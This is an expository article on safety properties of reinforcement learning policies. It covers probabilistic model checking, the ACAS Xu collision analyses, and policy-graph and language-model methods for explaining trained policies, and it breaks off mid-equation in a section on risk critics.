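# Explaining and formally verifying safety violations in trained reinforcement learning policies

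## Policies, safety properties and violations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent can encounter. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether a robot will brake for an unfamiliar obstacle, or how much insulin a dosing program will recommend after a skipped meal.

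People can assess the safety of a trained policy by explaining it, verifying it or trying to falsify it. Explanation methods summarise what the policy does in a form a person can follow. Formal verification checks the policy against a precisely stated requirement and returns a verdict. Falsification searches for runs in which the policy fails. All three rely on the same few definitions, which need some care because two people can disagree about whether a policy is safe and both be right if they have different properties in mind.

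### An environment, a policy, and the chain they form

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, defines it as a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions, a transition function $Tr$, a reward function, and a labelling that attaches facts such as "goal" or "collision" to states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $Tr(s,a)(s')$, which depends only on the current state and action. Some actions may be unavailable in some states. Verification uses the labels rather than the reward function, which matters for training.

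In the simplest case, a policy is a function $\pi$ from states to available actions. Fixing the policy determines the action in every state and leaves only probabilistic transitions. This gives the induced Markov chain, which moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $Tr(s,\pi(s))(s')$. Some policies choose actions at random, as in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), and the transition probability is then the average over actions, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Tr(s,a)(s')$. A run is a sequence of states that starts in $s_0$ and in which every transition has positive probability.

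A question about the MDP covers every possible policy, while a question about the chain covers only the policy that was fixed to build it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has about 22,500 states. Storm, a model checker (a program that computes whether a formal model satisfies a property), finds that the best policy for winning the game succeeds with probability 0.63. In the chain built from that policy, the probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.77, though another policy could reach 0.91. A safety judgement about a trained network needs the probability under that network's own policy, which corresponds to the 0.77 here.

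Both numbers also depend on the model being right. When Volk and colleagues let each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning was 0.43 under the probabilities least favorable to the players and 0.80 under the most favorable. The transition probabilities of a road or a patient are much less certain than those of a die.

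### Safety costs beside the reward

A designer can put safety into the reward, for example by subtracting points for collisions. Gross notes that such a penalty only trades collisions off against progress. An agent that gains enough reward by driving fast will still collide sometimes. A constrained MDP separates safety from reward by adding one or more safety cost functions to an ordinary MDP. Each function assigns a non-negative cost to every state-action pair, and the policy must maximise reward while staying within a cost limit.

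What the limit applies to varies more than one might expect. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common versions. Among the most popular is a cap on the expected total cost over a run. Another caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and a third caps the expected cost at each separate step. The expected total and the probability are related by an inequality:

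$$\Pr(\text{some visited state is unsafe}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe states visited}]$$

Suppose a policy enters a hazard zone in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for 20 steps. Its expected number of unsafe visits is 0.2, but its probability of ever being unsafe is 0.01. The policy therefore violates a limit of 0.05 on the expected count but satisfies the same limit on the probability. Keeping the undiscounted expected count below a number also keeps the probability below it, but the converse does not hold.

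Constraints of this kind act during training, whereas post-hoc methods start with a trained policy and leave it unchanged. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts post-hoc methods with intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design because it takes the form of, say, a short set of rules. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) makes a similar division and describes the post-hoc approach as drawing insights from a trained policy "without changing it". Many post-hoc methods build a second object, such as a decision tree that imitates the network. Of the works on interpretable policies in Saulières's survey, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. Because the surrogate is a different policy from the one that will drive the robot, its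 fidelity (how closely it matches the original) needs to be measured.

### Stating the requirement

A safety property states precisely what must not happen. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it informally as "something bad never happens" and gives the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. In a partly random environment, "never" is often too strict, so the property also needs a probability.

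Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson set out in 1994, is a language for such statements. A PCTL property has the form $P_{\sim p}(\rho)$. Here $\rho$ describes a kind of run, $p$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\sim$ is one of $<, \le, \ge, >$. The property holds if the runs that fit $\rho$ have a total probability that meets the bound. Three examples, read aloud:

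- $P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond\, \mathit{collision})$: "the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.01."
- $P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond^{\le 100}\, \mathit{unsafe})$: "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01."
- $P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg \mathit{collision}\ U\ \mathit{goal})$: "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal and does not collide on the way."

The diamond means "eventually" and $U$ means "until". The example with the 100-step limit comes from *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025), and Gross uses the other two. A robot that never moves from a place where nothing can hit it satisfies the collision bound but fails the until property. Anyone who wants a robot to be useful as well as harmless therefore has to specify both requirements.

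Model checkers can also return the probability itself instead of checking it against a bound. In Gross's example, a policy reaches its goal with probability 0.82, so it satisfies "at least 0.8" and violates "at least 0.9". Unless the policy is fixed first, PRISM, another widely used model checker, counts a bound on an MDP as true only if it holds under every possible policy, according to its manual page *The P operator*. A failure may then come from a policy that nobody intends to use.

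### A worked example

For example, suppose a cart moves along a corridor under a fixed policy. At each step, it remains in the corridor with probability 0.9, reaches the goal with probability 0.08, or crashes with probability 0.02. Reaching the goal or crashing ends the run. The resulting Markov chain has three states and can be checked by hand.

Let $x$ be the probability that a cart in the corridor ever crashes. The cart can crash on the next step, with probability 0.02, or stay in the corridor, with probability 0.9, and crash later with probability $x$. So $x = 0.02 + 0.9x$, which gives $x = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2$.

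With a time limit the calculation goes step by step, by a recursion that the lecture slides of RWTH Aachen University's *Advanced model checking* give in general form. Write $x_h$ for the probability of a crash within $h$ steps. Then $x_0 = 0$ and $x_h = 0.02 + 0.9\,x_{h-1}$. The values run 0.02, 0.038, 0.0542 and so on, and in closed form

$$x_h = 0.2 \times (1 - 0.9^h).$$

For ten steps this comes to about 0.13, so the property "the probability of a crash within 10 steps is at most 0.15" holds. The same cart under the same policy violates the property "the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.15", because the probability of a crash grows with the time limit, from 0.149 at 13 steps to 0.154 at 14.

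A computation like this covers every run the chain can produce, whereas simulation would estimate the same number from a sample of runs. Storm does the computation for chains with far more states, and Gross describes its answers as exact up to a small numerical error.

The cart also shows that expected cost can understate the probability of a crash. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the expected total cost is 0.2, the same as the probability of crashing, because a run can crash only once. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gives the matching result for rewards, that the probability of reaching a goal equals the value function of reinforcement learning if entering the goal earns 1, the run stops there, and nothing is discounted. Reinforcement learning usually discounts, multiplying a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$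 for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cart's expected cost drops to $0.02/(1 - 0.81)$, about 0.105. A policy that crashes one time in five would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.15 on expected discounted cost.

### Three things people call a violation

Authors use the word "violation" for at least three different events.

The narrowest kind of violation is an unsafe action in a single state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose network reads distance sensors and chooses between forward, left and right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the network must never choose forward, even if noise shifts the sensor readings by some bounded amount. Any reading within that range that leads the network to choose forward is a violation. Solvers built for neural networks can search for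 such a reading without a model of the environment.

A violation can also be a run that reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. The safety property then requires that no run from any permitted starting state reaches an unsafe state, and a single run that does so refutes it. Testing this property means testing the policy together with its environment.

A policy violates a probabilistic property when its failure probability exceeds the bound, so one bad run is usually not enough to prove a violation. If the cart crashes on its first step, that run refutes "the cart never crashes" but not "the cart crashes with probability at most 0.15 within 10 steps". To refute the 0.15 bound without a time limit, one has to collect crashing runs until their probabilities add up to more than 0.15. The most likely run crashes at step 1, with probability 0.02, the next at step 2, with probability 0.018,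 and so on, so 14 runs are needed. A counterexample to a probabilistic property is therefore often a set of runs, and a person who wants to know what went wrong has to read more than one.

None of these events guarantees the others. The robot may choose to move forward when facing an obstacle but not hit it because a wheel slips. It may also crash after a series of actions that each seemed safe.

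### Why good single decisions can add up to a bad run

In the corridor, the chance of a crash at any one step never exceeds 0.02, so the policy would always pass a rule that tolerates 0.02 per step. The cart would still crash in a fifth of its runs, because small risks accumulate over many steps. This is the simplest reason a policy can pass a check on single decisions and fail over a long run.

A second reason is that a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. A turn that is sensible in itself can take an aircraft to a position from which no later turn can keep it safe. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at each individual step and still violate safety as errors compound.

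The best-studied real case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute the policy from an MDP and stored it in an enormous table. Researchers later proposed compressing an early version of that table into 45 small neural networks. These networks were not trained by reinforcement learning, but they map states to actions as a reinforcement learning policy does. They became a popular test for verification tools, mostly on single decisions. According to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), researchers tested, for example, whether a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Verifying this property does not establish whether the aircraft collide.

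Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the networks' advisories could lead to a near-collision. They made every assumption in the system's favour, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the aircraft's states to a grid, worked backwards from collisions to the starting positions that lead to them, and replayed those starts on the original networks without rounding. They usually found a near-collision this way in under a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back in.

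Safety depended heavily on the drone's speed. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system was free of collisions when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

In a smaller example, Gross had a large language model write the weights of policy networks and then correct them against a list of states with their optimal actions. In one trial, the correction raised agreement with the list to 98.4% but made the policy violate a requirement about fuel reserves along its route. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the violation. This is only one trial, but it shows that high accuracy on individual decisions doesn't guarantee that the whole route meets the requirements.

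### What each activity sets out to deliver

An explanation is meant to help a person understand a policy's behavior. Saulières sorts explanations by their target, which can be the whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. A good explanation lets an engineer see why a robot cuts a corner, or notice that it ignores one of its sensors. But an explanation alone does not establish whether the policy is safe, because it can leave out a rare state in which the policy fails without any sign that something is missing.

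In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025), a model checker determines whether the Markov chain induced by a trained policy satisfies or violates a property. The chain is built state by state by querying the policy. A result of "satisfied" applies to every run of that chain, including runs that nobody thought to test, but not to anything outside it.

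Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe falsification as finding disturbances in the environment that cause a system to fail. Engineers use it when a system is too complex for formal verification, since it needs only a simulator and treats the policy as a black box. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes it from two harder tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. If falsification finds a crash, anyone can replay it to confirm that the policy can crash in the simulator. A single crash doesn't establish how often crashes happen, so the policy may still satisfy a probabilistic bound on failure.

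Finding no failures in testing is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a policy crashes in 1% of its runs, a tester who simulates 100 independent runs will see no crash with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes roughly 300 runs, and proportionally more if crashes are rarer.

Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each on encounters in which the aircraft were also closing in altitude. They found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, or about seven in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches must have had none. A tester who ran only one of those 93 would have seen no collisions in 1.5 million flights, even though the system was unsafe. The few collisions found all involved a drone flying at 343 feet per second or less, so they did not reveal the one at 964 feet per second.

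A proof rules out such surprises, but only for the system it describes. This limit matters most when the model is built from samples. Le and colleagues run Storm on a graph that they build from recorded runs of a policy. When Storm reports no violation, they don't conclude that the policy is safe, because the recordings may lack the transitions that lead to a violation.

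## How a policy is summarised as a graph

Le and colleagues give Storm an abstract policy graph, a format that researchers first devised for human readers. Each node is an abstract state, meaning a set of concrete states that the graph treats as one. Each edge is labelled with an action and the estimated probability that this action leads from one node to the next. A reader can find the node for the current state and follow the edges to see roughly what the policy will do over the next several steps. Saulières lists nine works that use some kind of graph as a readable substitute for an opaque policy.

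*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the format. Earlier methods mostly identified the input features behind individual decisions. Topin and Veloso argued that a human supervisor cannot tell from such explanations whether to trust a system, because they leave out what the agent will do next.

### Which states belong together

A graph with one node per state would be exact but too large to read, so the construction needs a rule for merging states. Ideally, two states share a node if the policy behaves similarly from both, now and at every later step. Checking this directly would mean averaging over all possible futures of every state. Topin and Veloso instead use the value function $V_\pi(s)$, which predicts the total reward the policy will collect from state $s$ onward. Training usually produces this function along with the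 policy. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar outcomes, so the agent probably treats them alike.

Grouping states by value and action is least reliable where safety matters, because it can put safe and dangerous states in the same group. Two positions five moves from the goal can have the same value even if one is on the edge of a drop, as long as the reward doesn't depend on the edge. If the policy also takes the same action in both, the method has no basis for separating them. Topin and Veloso allow other measures, so a user could group states by expected safety cost instead.

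*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule for grouping states. It covers policies that first translate a state into human-readable concepts, which can merge states that differ in their dynamics or value. To prevent this, the paper requires the states in a group to have nearly the same value for every action under the optimal policy, not just the same overall value.

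### Splitting and counting

Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, takes a policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The recordings can come from training, when the policy was still changing, so the algorithm first discards every transition in which the finished policy would have acted differently. It describes each state by yes/no features and then proceeds as follows:

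1. Sort the transitions into groups, one for each action.
2. Compute the importance of every feature within every group.
3. Find the highest importance anywhere. If it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, split that group in two according to the feature, recompute the importances in both halves, and repeat this step.
4. When no importance exceeds the threshold, make each group a node and estimate the edges by counting.

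The importance measure comes from earlier work on explaining classifiers. For a yes/no feature $f$ in a group $c$ it is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is absent and present, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of those states. The algorithm ignores the sign. Suppose a feature is absent in 60% of a group's states, with an average value of −5, and present in the other 40%, with an average value of −2. The values differ by 3, so the importance is $3 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 3 \times \sqrt{0.24}$, or about 1.47. A threshold of 1 therefore forces a split. Afterwards the feature is constant in each half and its importance there is zero, so the algorithm never splits the same states on it twice.

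Topin and Veloso interpret the importance as the expected change in value if the feature switches, and set the threshold to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action. The formula is less sensitive than this interpretation suggests, because the square root never exceeds 0.5. The importance is therefore at most half the difference in value, and far less for rare features. If a feature is present in 1% of the states, the square root is about 0.1, so the same difference of 3 gives an importance of about 0.3 and the group stays whole. The difference would have to exceed 10 to split the group. Ice on the road or a failed sensor could easily be that rare, and the graph would then group those states with ordinary ones.

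Step 4 estimates the probability of each edge by counting transitions. If 200 transitions start in one node and 150 of them end in a second node, the edge from the first to the second gets a probability of 0.75. Transitions that end a run go to a final node, which leads only to itself. The result is a Markov chain like the cart's, except that its states are groups and its probabilities are estimates.

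APG Gen also takes fairly little computation. A transition can go through at most as many splits as there are features, and each split requires one pass over the features. The running time therefore grows quadratically with the number of features and linearly with the number of transitions.

### Tests in an artificial factory

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on PrereqWorld, a manufacturing task they designed for this, in which the agent has to produce a target item. Making an item may require other items as parts, and usually consumes them. A state records which of the $m$ items the agent has, so there are $2^m$ states, and the agent loses one point for every step that doesn't produce the target. In one graph, a node contains exactly the states in which items 2 and 3 are present, and the policy's action there is to make item 1. Item 1 requires items 2 and 3 as parts, so a person who knows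 the production rules can confirm that the policy is correct here.

The first test had 15 items, which gives 32,768 states. APG Gen received transitions from only some of these states and had to identify which features matter to the policy in a given state. It classified features correctly more than 93% of the time with 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time with 80% of them. Topin and Veloso attribute the remaining errors to the greedy order of the splits.

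The graph was also used to predict the policy's actions several steps ahead. When production always worked the same way, the predictions were consistently correct. When chance determined which parts were used up, accuracy fell gradually as the predictions reached further ahead.

The last test measured how large the graphs become. As the number of states rose from 32 to 1,073,741,824, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. This slow growth helps readability, but APG Gen needed a lot of data to build the graphs. It received transitions from half of all non-terminal states, about 268 million in the largest case. Topin and Veloso also computed the policies and values by value iteration, an exact method for small problems, rather than by training a neural network. The tests therefore do not show how well the graphs work when the value function is learned and contains errors.

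### What merging states loses

To look more than one step ahead, a reader of the graph has to assume that the next node depends only on the current one. This is true of concrete states by the definition of an MDP, but it may not be true of groups of states, and one of Topin and Veloso's examples shows why.

The example has four items. The target needs items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up an item 4. An agent with nothing should therefore make item 4, then item 3, then another item 4, and finally the target. The policy makes item 4 in two different situations: at the start, where the value is −3, and after item 3 is finished, where it is −1. If the two are equally common in the data, the importance of having item 3 is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. That doesn't exceed a threshold of 1, so by the formula both situations stay in one node. Half of the transitions out of this node lead to making item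 3 and half to making the target. The real process is deterministic, but in the graph an agent that starts with nothing has an even chance of making the target at its second step, which is impossible.

A lower threshold would separate the two situations. Such merges evidently did little harm in the deterministic tests, since the predictions were consistently right, but they could do more on a road. Suppose half the states in a node involve cars that entered a junction from the left and always get through, and the other half involve cars that entered from the right and always crash. The graph gives both groups a crash probability of 0.5, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

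Some policies cause this problem even before any merging. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) note in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that an agent may need to remember earlier states to decide what to do. A graph built from single states can only average over those memories.

### Clustering a few hundred steps

Topin and Veloso's method requires yes/no features and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) requires neither and gives the nodes names in English. McCalmon, Le and colleagues introduced it in *CAPS* (2022), and Liu, McCalmon and colleagues extended it in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023).

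CAPS works from fewer than 500 time steps of recorded behaviour. For each step it stores the state, the action, the next state, the state's value, and the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. It then clusters the steps with CLTree, an algorithm that scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. Regions dense with real points form leaves of the tree, and each leaf becomes an abstract state. Cutting the tree higher up merges neighbouring clusters, so a user can choose between a coarse graph and a detailed one.

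For users who don't want to choose, CAPS picks the height of the tree that gives the lowest total for

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\bigl(V_{gt}(c) - V_{est}(c)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} H(\Pi(c)) \;+\; \alpha\,|C|.$$

Here $C$ is the set of clusters at a given height. In the first term, $V_{gt}(c)$ is the average value of the states in cluster $c$, and $V_{est}(c)$ is the value estimated from the graph, which is the average value of the neighbouring clusters, weighted by the edge probabilities and discounted by one step. A large difference suggests that the edges are wrong. The second term is the average entropy of the actions within a cluster, which is zero if the policy takes the same action in all of the cluster's states. The third term adds a penalty of $\alpha$ for every node to keep the graph small enough to read.

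The first term is a flawed measure of the edges because $V_{est}$ omits the reward for the step itself. In a task that subtracts a point per step, the term would not be zero even for a perfect graph. The terms also have different units, so which graph is "optimal" depends on the reward scale and the penalty. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the first term by a hundred, and CAPS may then select a larger graph of the same policy unless someone adjusts $\alpha$.

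Liu and colleagues' longest example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to get out of a valley. The car can't build up enough speed by driving straight at the hill. In the CAPS graph, the policy mixes accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting at the bottom, until the car is high on the left slope. There it stops accelerating and lets gravity carry the car down and up the other side. Someone who knew only the task might well expect the policy to head right from the start.

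CAPS colours critical nodes red, meaning those whose states are supposedly where the choice of action matters most. It averages the policy's entropy over each node and marks the tenth of nodes with the lowest averages. For policies that give no probabilities, it uses the gap between the highest and lowest action values instead.

Low entropy shows that the policy is sure of its action, not that the situation is dangerous. In the blackjack graph, the two critical nodes are among those where the player has a good hand, the dealer does not, and the policy declines another card. These are among the easiest decisions in the game. A policy can also be confidently wrong, or undecided when facing a hazard. Because the rule is relative, it highlights the tenth of nodes where the policy is most decisive, even if none of them involves risk. *xSRL* (2024), a later method from the CAPS team, adds estimates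 of safety costs to the graph for reasons like these.

### Measuring fidelity

McCalmon and colleagues define the fidelity of a graph as the share of the agent's actions that match those given by the graph. They ran each trained policy for about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. The two baselines were Topin and Veloso's method and a 2016 method by Zahavy and colleagues that clusters states using hand-made features.

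CAPS matched or beat both in four of five environments. The exception was a simple grid task, called Gridworld in the 2022 paper and Cliffworld in the 2023 paper, which uses a partly different set of environments. The policy for this task is so regular that Topin and Veloso's method can practically memorise the action for each state. Fidelity was also similar whether policies were trained with the PPO or the DQN algorithm, which suggests that CAPS does not depend on how the agent learned.

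These comparisons are fair, but they measure only whether single actions match, not where those actions lead. A graph can therefore give the right action in every node and still have wrong probabilities on its edges. A perfect match is also impossible for a policy that chooses at random. If the policy goes left 60% of the time in some state and right 40%, a graph that names one action there can match at most 60% of its choices.

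Rare situations have little effect on the graph or its fidelity score. If a type of state makes up one step in a thousand, a sample of 500 independent steps would miss it about 61% of the time, and the graph would then have no data on it. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so a sample drawn from one run is even more likely to miss it. A fidelity test of 2,000 steps would include that type of state about twice, so even if the graph were wrong both times, its score would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

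More data helps up to a point. *CausalXRL* (2026) fits causal graphs over state features and actions, using 200 episodes per trained agent in tasks such as landing a spacecraft. Its stated aim is still only to be faithful to the policy's behaviour over those episodes, and explicitly not to recover the network's internal computation.

### Labels that are mostly true

CAPS builds its English labels after clustering. A user supplies predicates, short statements that are true or false of any state, such as "moving left slowly". CAPS includes a predicate in a node's label if it is true of more than a fraction $\beta$ of the node's states.

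This step derives from a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah, which accepted a predicate only if it held in every state being described. McCalmon and colleagues found that this often left no predicates to report, especially with more data, because a single state where a predicate is false rules it out. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the older method produced no explanation for one node. CAPS described the same node as a standing pole on a cart that is on the left or in the middle and moving left or right.

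The longer label is easier to relate to the task, but it is less informative than it seems, because "moving left or right" excludes only a cart at rest. More seriously, a label can omit the states that matter. With $\beta$ at 0.8, a node in which the road is clear in 90% of states gets the label "road clear", and a person reading the graph cannot tell that there is something on the road in the other 10%.

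CAPS joins the frequent predicates in a node with "and" or "or". The user first sorts predicates into groups whose members exclude each other, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly", and CAPS joins two frequent predicates from the same group with "or". For any other pair, it computes their correlation within the node and uses "and" only if the correlation is high.

Correlation measures whether two predicates vary together, not whether both are usually true. Suppose that each of two predicates is true of 95% of a node's states, and that the exceptions never overlap. Their correlation is then about −0.05, so CAPS would join them with "or", even though "and" would be right for 90% of the states. If a predicate is true of every state in the node, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined.

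McCalmon and colleagues point out that badly chosen predicates can't damage the graph's accuracy, because the labels are added after the clustering. For the same reason, a high fidelity score is no evidence that the labels are right. The labels need a separate test, and Liu and colleagues did test CAPS graphs on people.

### Building the nodes from predicates

Defining nodes by their predicate values avoids misleading labels. Two states then share a node only if every predicate has the same value in both, so a node's description is true of every state in it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build their graphs this way and estimate $P(s', a \mid s)$, the joint probability that the agent in node $s$ takes action $a$ and arrives in node $s'$, by counting. They need only observations of the agent acting, not its network or value function.

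Adding predicates increases the number of nodes. Ten yes/no predicates allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, while the amount of data stays the same. Each node therefore has fewer observations, which makes its probabilities less reliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the critical states, which most need explaining, are often the less frequent ones. With too few predicates, however, the graph merges situations that a person would want to keep apart.

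They also use the graph to calculate how likely the agent is to do something a user specifies. The user defines a "desire", which is an action in a particular kind of state, such as delivering soup when a kitchen agent is holding it at the counter. The "intention" is the probability that the agent, starting from a given node, will eventually fulfil that desire. This is the same kind of quantity as the probability that the cart ever crashes. The program calculates it by working backwards through the graph, dropping contributions below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. A user counts an intention as present if its probability reaches a chosen threshold.

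Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a self-driving car in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They used 830 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, each about 20 seconds long with 40 frames, and described every frame by 11 predicates such as speed, lane position and whether a pedestrian is ahead. Some predicates have up to five values, so 122,880 combinations are theoretically possible, nearly four times the number of frames. Many of those combinations never occur in traffic, but with so many possible combinations and so few frames, an unusual node can be based on very little data.

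Using the graph with a threshold of 0.5, Montese and colleagues attributed at least one of the listed intentions to the car 75.7% of the time, and those intentions had a 92.0% probability of being fulfilled. For unsafe behaviour, such as ignoring a stop sign, the figures were 6.2% and 85.9%. These figures are calculated from the graph itself and measure how much of the recorded driving fits the chosen vocabulary. Testing how well the graph predicts the car's behaviour would require a comparison with new drives.

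Montese and colleagues' results depend heavily on the predicates and the data. The nuScenes map records where traffic lights are but not their colour, so running a red light and driving through on green look the same in the graph. They assumed that every light was red, and under that assumption the car failed to slow down in 16.4% of cases. In one scene, the graph showed a lane change later than it happened. They traced the error to a piece of lane divider missing from the map, which had made the predicates inaccurate.

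In the same scene, another vehicle cuts in and the car brakes. When asked why the car braked, the program linked the braking to a left lane change, because braking had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognise that the car probably braked to avoid a collision, but collision avoidance was not on the list. The graph therefore could not give the correct explanation for the most safety-relevant action in the scene.

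Running a policy graph as an agent tests it more fully than comparing single actions, because it exposes errors that build up over many steps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their group that built agents from policy graphs and found their behaviour comparable to that of the original policies.

Some graphs with predicates show only how the policy picks its action. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), a node is a test such as "is $x$ greater than 0?", and following the answers leads to the permitted actions. The diagram resembles a decision tree in which branches can share their lower parts. It doesn't show what happens after an action, so a reader can't use it to trace a path to an accident.

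### Summaries written by language models

Language models can be used to replace the graph with a paragraph, but authors disagree about how much of the work to give them. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a cautious design in which the model only interprets the user's question. An ordinary algorithm then summarises the data, on the grounds that language models are made for text and not for long tables of numbers. The method describes the most frequent states, so it can still answer when every condition occurs with the action in question, a case in which an older predicate method reports nothing informative. It also turns each explanation into rules, so that the explanation's fidelity to the agent's actual behaviour can be checked.

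*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise a policy. A captioning program first translates recorded runs into sentences, for instance that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then reads 50 captioned episodes and describes the agent's strategy. Because the model's answers vary, SySLLM requests ten summaries and represents each as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It ranks the summaries by their distance from the average and keeps the one in the middle, since the closest tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

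A later version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), compared the model's summaries with summaries by graduate students who research reinforcement learning. Each student watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and matched them, giving half marks for partial agreement. The model's summaries covered 84.0% of the students' claims, and 83.9% of the model's claims were supported. Coverage was lowest, at 68.7%, for an agent trained to unlock a door as quickly as possible.

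Every expert rejected the claim that an agent often checks for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares. The captions record positions and moves, and the model added the "checking". Newer models may add fewer unsupported details, but a fluent sentence gives the reader no probability to check and no count of the episodes it is based on.

Agreement with experts is also a weak test for rare failures, because two minutes of video may contain none. An agent that could see only a few squares around it failed to unlock the door in 23% of episodes. In the points that Admoni and colleagues print from its summary, the agent has a narrow view but finds keys and doors efficiently and uses them correctly. Someone reading only those points would not suspect how often it fails.

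Even so, 75.5% of the 192 participants in a study by Admoni and colleagues preferred these text summaries to a video of selected highlights. When asked to pick out the described agent from three short clips, the two groups did about equally well.

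## How explanations show risk, and whether people can use them

According to Saulières, an explanation of one action is usually called "local" and an explanation of the whole policy "global". For example, an answer to "Why did the robot turn left just now?" is local, while a policy graph is global. Neither kind shows risk unless someone adds that information. The reason for a left turn may have nothing to do with safety, and a node in a policy graph shows the usual action but not how often runs from that node end badly.

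### The risk critic

*xSRL*, the extension of CAPS, begins with a local explanation that consists of two numbers for a state and an action: the reward the agent can expect, and the safety cost. The cost comes from a risk critic, a learned function that predicts the future safety cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}_{risk}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma_{risk}^{\,t'-t}\, c(s_{t'},a_{t'}) \;\Big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Bigr].$$

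Here $c$ is the safety cost of one step, $T$ is the last step of the run, and $\gamma_{risk}$ discounts later costs. The critic learns from recorded transitions, so it works for any trained policy without access to its network.

Training doesn't have to wait for a run to end. For each transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the standard target combines the cost of the step with the critic's own estimate for the next state:

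$$y_t = c_t + \gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\bigl[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a')\bigr].$$

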